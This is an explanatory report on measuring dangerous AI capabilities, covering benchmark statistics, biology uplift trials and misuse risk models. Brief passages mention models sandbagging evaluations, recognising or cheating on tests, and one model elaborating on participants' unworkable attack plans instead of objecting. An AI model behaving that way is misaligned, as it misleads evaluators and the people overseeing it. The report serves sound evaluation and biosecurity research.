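Suppose a model solves 14 of 20 tasks. The 20 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the testers might have set, so the model's true success rate could be higher or lower than 70%. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. A second model that solved 10 of 20 would have an interval of 30% to 70%, so the test is too small to say with confidence which model is better. With 140 of 200 tasks solved, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

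Running the same 20 tasks ten times shows how much the model's results vary on those tasks, but adds nothing about the tasks the testers left out, so it can't replace writing 200 tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Now suppose the model solves none of the 20. The highest true success rate that fits this result reasonably well is the one at which 20 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

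(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 14%.

An attacker with a 14% chance of success on each independent try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. To bring the upper limit on the per-try chance down to 5%, testers need about 60 tries without a success, and for 1% they need about 300.

Ruling out a capability takes more evidence than showing it. One genuine success on a realistic task shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. Repeated failures may mean that the model lacks the capability, but they can also result from weak elicitation, refusals, sandbagging or too few tasks. A larger sample addresses only the last of these problems.

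An easy test is more useful for ruling out a capability than for showing that a model has it. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a quiz about laboratory troubleshooting. Real laboratory work is harder than the quiz, so a model's score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert skill, while a higher score would be only weak evidence for it. Easy tests can rule out a capability only while models still fail them. Reflection's Beam scored far above the median expert on its pathogen quiz, so that quiz cannot rule anything out for Beam.

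Comparisons across models also suffer from small samples. Wang and colleagues found that, among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

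### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure consistency. Its 544 puzzles form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. They ran each model on every puzzle six times and used the results to estimate how often it would solve all four puzzles in a family four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

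| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores less than seven points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points below when all 16 answers to a puzzle have to be right. If Astra's errors were spread randomly across the puzzles, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few puzzles that it almost always gets wrong. Averaged across all the models, about half the shortfall came from puzzles a model failed on every run, and the other half from puzzles it sometimes solved.

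These error rates are higher than they would be on everyday simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least one earlier model had failed. The difference between the columns is still useful for judging danger, and testers should lead with the figure that fits the harm pathway in the written claim. The chance of succeeding at least once matters most for someone probing a network for a weakness, who can often retry easily. Consistency matters more for growing a virus, where one bad instruction may waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

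### Agreement between graders and laboratories

Open-ended answers need a grader, who may be a human expert or another model. Raw agreement between graders can mislead. If two graders each pass 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by luck alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

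If these two graders agree on 88% of answers, kappa is only 0.33. Caban checked 55 papers on evaluating agents, chosen to illustrate the main problems, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He proposes a minimum of 0.70 on a measure related to kappa for safety scoring, and 0.80 where the score decides whether a developer may deploy a model.

A grading rule can be wrong even when agreement is good. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests, each with its own prompts and automated scorer. They collected answers from 13 open-source models and ran every scorer on every set of answers. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while a stricter scorer that looks for specific harmful details rated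 about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because they tested so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations of scorer and prompts, but one model in the middle moved across nine rank positions. A developer that reports a middling score should therefore also report the result from a second scorer.

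Organizations can also get different results from the same test because they run it differently. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) noticed in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question, on which its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, requires models to select every correct option. In its version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's easier format may have hidden a real improvement from o1 to o3, although OpenAI also used an early, slightly different set of questions.

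### Whether the test covers the capability

A test can be repeatable and fairly graded but still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that AI companies keep in-house.

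Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked construct validity by comparing harms across benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure how models handle fraud, they should rank the models in a similar order on fraud. Their agreement should at least be closer than the agreement between one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on other harms. Only four of the ten harm categories met this standard, all narrowly:

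| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

For privacy, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark the tester picked than on how the model handles privacy. But the categories were matched by label, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks may arise because they use "privacy" to mean different things.

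A single benchmark can also mix several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one overall tendency to refuse could explain which items each model passed on HarmBench, part of a Stanford safety leaderboard. It used the results of 81 models on 398 items. A statistical model with three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out results better than the best one with a single tendency. Its average error was 0.258, against 0.322.

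The copyright items stood out most, probably because a model can recite a protected text only if it has memorised it. But even without those items, assuming two tendencies predicted better than assuming one. Of the 398 items, 100 concern copyright and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A developer could therefore raise a model's total score by training it not to recite books, without changing how it answers questions about weapons.

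Mixing the behaviours also distorts comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal tendencies still differed on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately within each type of request, they differed on only one. With 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, the researchers could not rule out real differences between the developers.

Three related datasets on the same leaderboard were not useful for this analysis because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between the models taking them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. Public tests may not exist for some dangers. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication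 or autonomous AI development.

### What an evaluation report must disclose

Outsiders can make these checks only if developers publish enough detail. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. The developers could have learned from one another. For the virology test, Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

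*STREAM* covers the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks. It allows developers to withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them and publishes a statement. Its main requirements are:

- the capability and threat that the test concerns, and the scores that would show or rule out the capability, with a note of whether the developer set them beforehand
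- an example task and answer, and how typical they are
- the number of tasks, the answer format, and any change from the benchmark's usual method
- who wrote the answer key and who checked it
- who or what graded the answers, how closely human graders agreed, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with humans or with other automated graders
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
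- the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that went into elicitation
- average or best scores, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
- a human baseline and how the testers recruited the people, or a reason for not having one
- the overall conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it
- how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment

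The audits and experiments above justify five additions:

- separate counts of refusals, unfinished answers and technical errors
- checks for leaked answers, including scores on unpublished tasks
- what a constant answer or a do-nothing agent would score
- separate results for each behaviour that the total combines, and the total under a second scorer
- signs that the model recognised the test or cheated, and how many transcripts the testers read to look for them

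## Testing whether the model helps people do the dangerous task

A model can reliably score well on a virology quiz and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. An uplift trial directly tests whether the model helps people. Researchers give the model to some people and not to others, set everyone the same task, and compare how many in each group succeed. The result is evidence of predictive validity because it concerns what happens when people use the capability outside the test.

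### Setting up the trial

Participants have to be randomly assigned to use the model or work without it. If they choose for themselves, people who are good with computers will tend to pick the model, and the researchers will credit it with their skill. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three groups, known as arms: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether the people added anything or just passed on its answers. Trials in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples, usually leave out the AI-only arm because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

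The written claim already names the comparison, which may be an older model instead of the internet alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was harmless, but a biology trial could use the same design without having to keep half the participants away from AI.

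Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so the trial needs a safe substitute task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for choosing one, drawn up after a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The task should stay safe even when someone gets it wrong, resemble the work the attacker in the claim would have to do, and be hard enough that hardly anyone succeeds without AI. Success should depend on a measurement rather than an observer's impression. The task should also be split into segments that everyone attempts, so that a person who fails early still provides evidence about the later segments.

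Participants who don't know how to use a model will make it look weaker than it is. But if researchers train only the people who get the model, they can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the model. Training everyone before assigning them to groups solves both problems.

Whether the model's safeguards should be on during the trial also depends on the claim being tested. If they are on, the trial partly measures how well these participants get around them, and a determined attacker may be better at that.

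Participants will know whether they are using a chatbot, so researchers can't blind them as a drug trial does with a placebo. Researchers can still blind the people who assess the results. They should also name the main outcome (the primary endpoint) in a public register before the trial begins. Otherwise they could measure a dozen outcomes and report only the most favorable one.

### How many people it takes

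The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the model makes no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

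Suppose 5% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. The variances for the two groups are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which add up to 0.235. Dividing this by the squared difference in success rates, 0.2², and multiplying by 7.85 (the factor for 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level) gives about 46 people per arm. If the model raises the rate only from 5% to 10%, the same calculation gives about 430 per arm.

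| Success without the model | Success with it | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 | 91 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 | 149 |

When successes are rare, researchers use exact tests that need somewhat larger groups than these.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They measure uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, and suggest planning the trial to detect the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, such as five. If 5% of people succeed without AI, the trial needs 76 people per arm. A trial of that size would probably miss a model that doubled the number of novices who succeed.

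The ratio is also unreliable in small trials. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person in ten succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model had created a new capability, but one lucky participant could produce the same result, so researchers should report the raw counts beside the ratio.

The table also shows a limit to the advice from Los Alamos to choose a task that almost nobody can do unaided. Such a task works well if the model helps a lot. If the model only doubles a tiny success rate, nearly everyone in both groups fails, and detecting the difference takes about eight times as many people as detecting a doubling from 25%.

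Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten laboratory employees with no bench experience to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about half the time. With five people per group, the gap would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant in a two-sided test.

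After a second attempt, the totals were four successes with the model and three without it. However, the paper describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so even the internet group's success rate is hard to interpret.

The researchers call the results consistent with uplift but say the pilot was too small to establish it. They also argue that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on recording how people use the model and where they fail. This is sensible for a pilot. For example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how large the effect is, which a study of ten people can't show.

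### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest wet-lab trial so far. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

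The study had five tasks, all using safe materials: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Together they model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was completing cell culture, cloning and virus production. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

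An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment.

Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples so that the staff assessing them could not tell which group each sample came from. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because the original was unrealistic given the supplies. The analysts didn't yet know who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

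| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

*P* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05. The primary endpoint showed no sign that AI helped. AI may have helped with cell culture, where the people who had it also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The significant result for regular attenders needs more caution, because excluding people after assignment can unbalance the groups, and the team tested several outcomes without correcting for the added chance of a false positive.

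The trial had far less statistical power than its designers planned. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the tasks, and Hong and colleagues calculate that this left a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, meaning a rise to about 12% completing them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

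For the primary result, a standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial would therefore count against a claim that these models raise completion by ten points, like the one in the earlier claim sheet for biology. The result is much less reassuring in relative terms, because the interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. For cell culture, the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +28 points, so the trial neither establishes nor rules out a ten-point gain on that task.

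Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in cloning. This partial progress deserves some weight, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, and an attacker may have no deadline. But it doesn't prove that they would eventually succeed, because AI may help least with the later steps.

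The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

### Larger gains at a computer

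At about the same time, novices using models of the same generation did much better on computer-based ("in silico") tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

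The 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, while expert virologists without AI averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts averaged 31.0%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better relative to experts than they are.

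The design has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, and they switched between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Although they gave a large number of answers, the results are better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online.

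Even so, the gap between the two studies is too wide for these flaws to explain. Model generation doesn't explain it either, since both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A likelier reason is that a person can answer a written question by copying what the model says, but in a lab they still have to carry out the work. Models working alone beat novices with AI on most of the written tests. On one molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% against the novices' 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

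One result suggests where the help came from. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and novices with AI scored slightly lower than novices without AI (53.4% against 58.2%). They suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper. The evidence is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

The study left the models' safeguards on, and the researchers report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This suggests that safeguards on mid-2025 models rarely hindered novices on tasks like these. The figure doesn't measure how often participants got past a safeguard, because those who never mentioned a refusal may not have met one.

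### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people attributed the laboratory result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that is gained through practice and hard to write down. On this view, a model can tell a novice what to do but can't teach the hands-on skill, so better models will help novices only a little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still lists tacit knowledge and experimental skills as significant barriers for non-experts.

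Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a collaboration between the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and assembly method before starting any bench work. A model should be good at making that choice because it involves no physical work.

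According to the trial's original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as if 44 people had failed at the bench. But many had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Going by what people used in their final attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found:

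| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

So 31 people would have failed however skilled they were at the bench, and 17 failed after choosing correctly. Among those who chose correctly, the success rate was 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than 12 in 56, or 21%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed a model's mistakes or asked better questions may also have been more careful at the bench.

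The trial's designers expected AI to help most with cloning. In planning the trial, they assumed it would raise the success rate on that task from 58.5% to 85.5%. Instead, cloning was the only task that the AI group did not finish more often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often recommended wrong sequences and reagents. The reanalysis shows how much damage such errors could do. How much they reduced the measured uplift also depends on how often the internet group chose wrongly without AI.

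Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement matters for novices, who often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice and did not observe people following it.

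In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make the related argument that laboratory skill was never much of a barrier. They object to treating everything from pipetting to expert judgement as one kind of knowledge. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They cite the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year as evidence that basic skills are within reach. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't need it.

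Students in a competition usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so their results are imperfect evidence of what a person working alone in secret could do. The Active Site trial provides better evidence, and its cell culture results support Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group mastered this task, which the trial team had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

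But poor bench skill is still part of the explanation. Of the 29 people who chose correctly in the cloning task, 17 still failed, and only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks. The evidence fits a mixture of causes, in which wrong advice stopped more people in cloning than poor bench skill did, at least among those who got as far as requesting materials. That makes the trial less reassuring about newer models than it first seemed, because developers can correct a model's advice much faster than a novice can gain years of experience.

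Expert judgement may be harder for models to supply. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions, asked what to do next, and compared their answers with what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one. The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing the next one, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could give such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, which is a reason to expect people with some training to get more out of these models.

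### Trials with trained biologists

The published evidence on trained people comes largely from the system cards that developers release with their models. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence, wrote a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic gave them 16 hours and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

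| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody produced a protocol without a critical failure. The best protocol had two, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The trial therefore found uplift if the endpoint is the number of critical failures, but not if it is the number of workable protocols, since neither group produced any.

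The groups are too small for fine comparisons. Opus 4.6 did worse here than the older Opus 4.5, but this could be due to chance, or to the biologists with Opus 4.5 having four days to complete their 16 hours while the others had three. The model working alone also did about as well as the biologists using it, much as in the computer-based study of novices.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External graders found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of objecting. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model described the same fault. Their median rating for uplift was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Several felt that it helped most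 in the areas they knew least about, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those areas.

All of this work was done on paper. Anthropic stresses that even experts with a perfect protocol would still be far from a working virus. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would provide the missing evidence, but it would be much harder to run than one with novices. In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's organisers explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and work that could help an attacker needs closer oversight.

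These results also cover only one model at one point in 2026. By August, Anthropic had written that its newer Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

### Why uplift is a surrogate endpoint

No trial can count biological attacks, so researchers count successes at laboratory tasks. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. In haemochromatosis, for example, a patient's iron level is a surrogate for liver disease. It is quick to measure and plausibly connected to the disease, but researchers still have to show that a treatment that lowers it makes patients healthier.

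In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what researchers measured in any AI safety evaluation and which claims that supports. In the Active Site trial, researchers measured whether novices could complete separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. The cloning task was simpler than it would be in practice. The novices also didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do in secret. Real uplift on these tasks could therefore make little difference to the number of attacks if most would-be attackers give up or fail at some other point.

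The trial can also understate the danger. The participants could not study at home, ask a person for help or carry on after eight weeks. Attackers could do all three, and some might learn to use the models far better than the average volunteer. METR's post adds that people may later build tools that make a model more useful than it was during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for these reasons.

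Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a stand-in task by testing how well performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks. They would accept a stand-in that explains a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. That leaves three quarters unexplained, and researchers can never include the dangerous task itself in the test. The check can make the link from bench skill to harm more plausible, but researchers have to estimate how strong that link is by other means.

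### How quickly the results date

Preparing the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the team published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's post compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology benchmarks. The post's author thinks a shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

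As of early December 2026, no wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Most of the newer evidence comes from tests of the models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes another evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out part of a laboratory workflow in simulation. Both involve more realistic work than a quiz, but neither shows what happens when a novice follows the model's advice in a real lab.

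Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, to avoid waiting for a new trial for each new model. Researchers would fit an equation to past trials, use it to estimate a model's uplift from its scores, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate looked worrying. There are currently too few trials to fit such an equation. The evidence so far also gives reason not to rely on benchmarks alone. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet novices with access to o3 were no more likely than the internet group to complete the core tasks.

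## Estimating how much harm the capability would add

A trial can show that a model helps people complete a dangerous task. The harm from that help also depends on how many people would try, how often, where they would fail and how much damage each success would do. A risk model splits a harm pathway into factors like these, gives each a number and combines the numbers.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the version that the research group SaferAI uses for deliberate misuse:

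expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Most attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. The chance of success is therefore the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given that the first worked, and so on:

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × *P*(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂) × …

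The vertical bar means "given". The condition matters because an intruder who already has an administrator's password is much more likely to reach the backup server than one who has only just broken in.

### A ransomware gang without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work through an example. A gang of about ten people with $1 million breaks into firms of 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, copies their data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The estimates below are for gangs that get no meaningful help from AI. The last column is a judgement about how much a benchmark could reveal about each term when gangs do get such help.

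| Term | Best estimate | Plausible range | What a benchmark can tell us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack this way | 10 | 1 to 40 | Little: joining the trade takes money and contacts as well as skill |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Something: automation saves time, but more attacks also bring more risk of arrest |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Varies by step: for example, 20% to 90% for running software on the victim's machines | Most: some benchmark tasks resemble the steps |
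| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery alone | Very little: it depends mainly on the victim's finances and backups |

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the gang's chances of success at each of the nine steps. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its software there, a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges and a 65% chance of moving to other machines. Its chance at each of the other five steps is 80% to 90%. Multiplying the four terms in the table gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

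Some of these numbers are little better than guesses. SaferAI arrived at ten gangs by taking about 700 groups and individuals that rent ransomware from its developers and multiplying by a series of rough estimates, such as the proportion that attack firms of this size. Varying the number of gangs alone across its plausible range moves the total from $10 million to $410 million.

SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It altered three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to the three altered ones. This is encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch bad probabilities, but the test involved only one person, and the number of gangs is probably harder for anyone to check.

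Benchmarks are most informative about the chance of success, but that chance can't exceed 100%. A model that made getting in certain would raise the chance of success at that step from 60% to 100%, increasing expected damage by two thirds. The number of gangs has no such limit, and the experts SaferAI consulted disagreed about how far AI would increase it. Some pointed out that the hardest part of entering the trade isn't technical, since LockBit, once a leading ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could use old ransomware code instead of partnering with an existing operation.

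### From a hacking test to a probability

In March 2025, SaferAI made its first attempt to estimate one of these terms from a benchmark. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Each challenge comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, so the challenges can be roughly ranked by difficulty.

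In their six-part scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to staff at a large US company, installs malware, moves through the network and steals data or money. The pilot covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of completing this step without AI at 25%. The experts had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the model with no safeguards.

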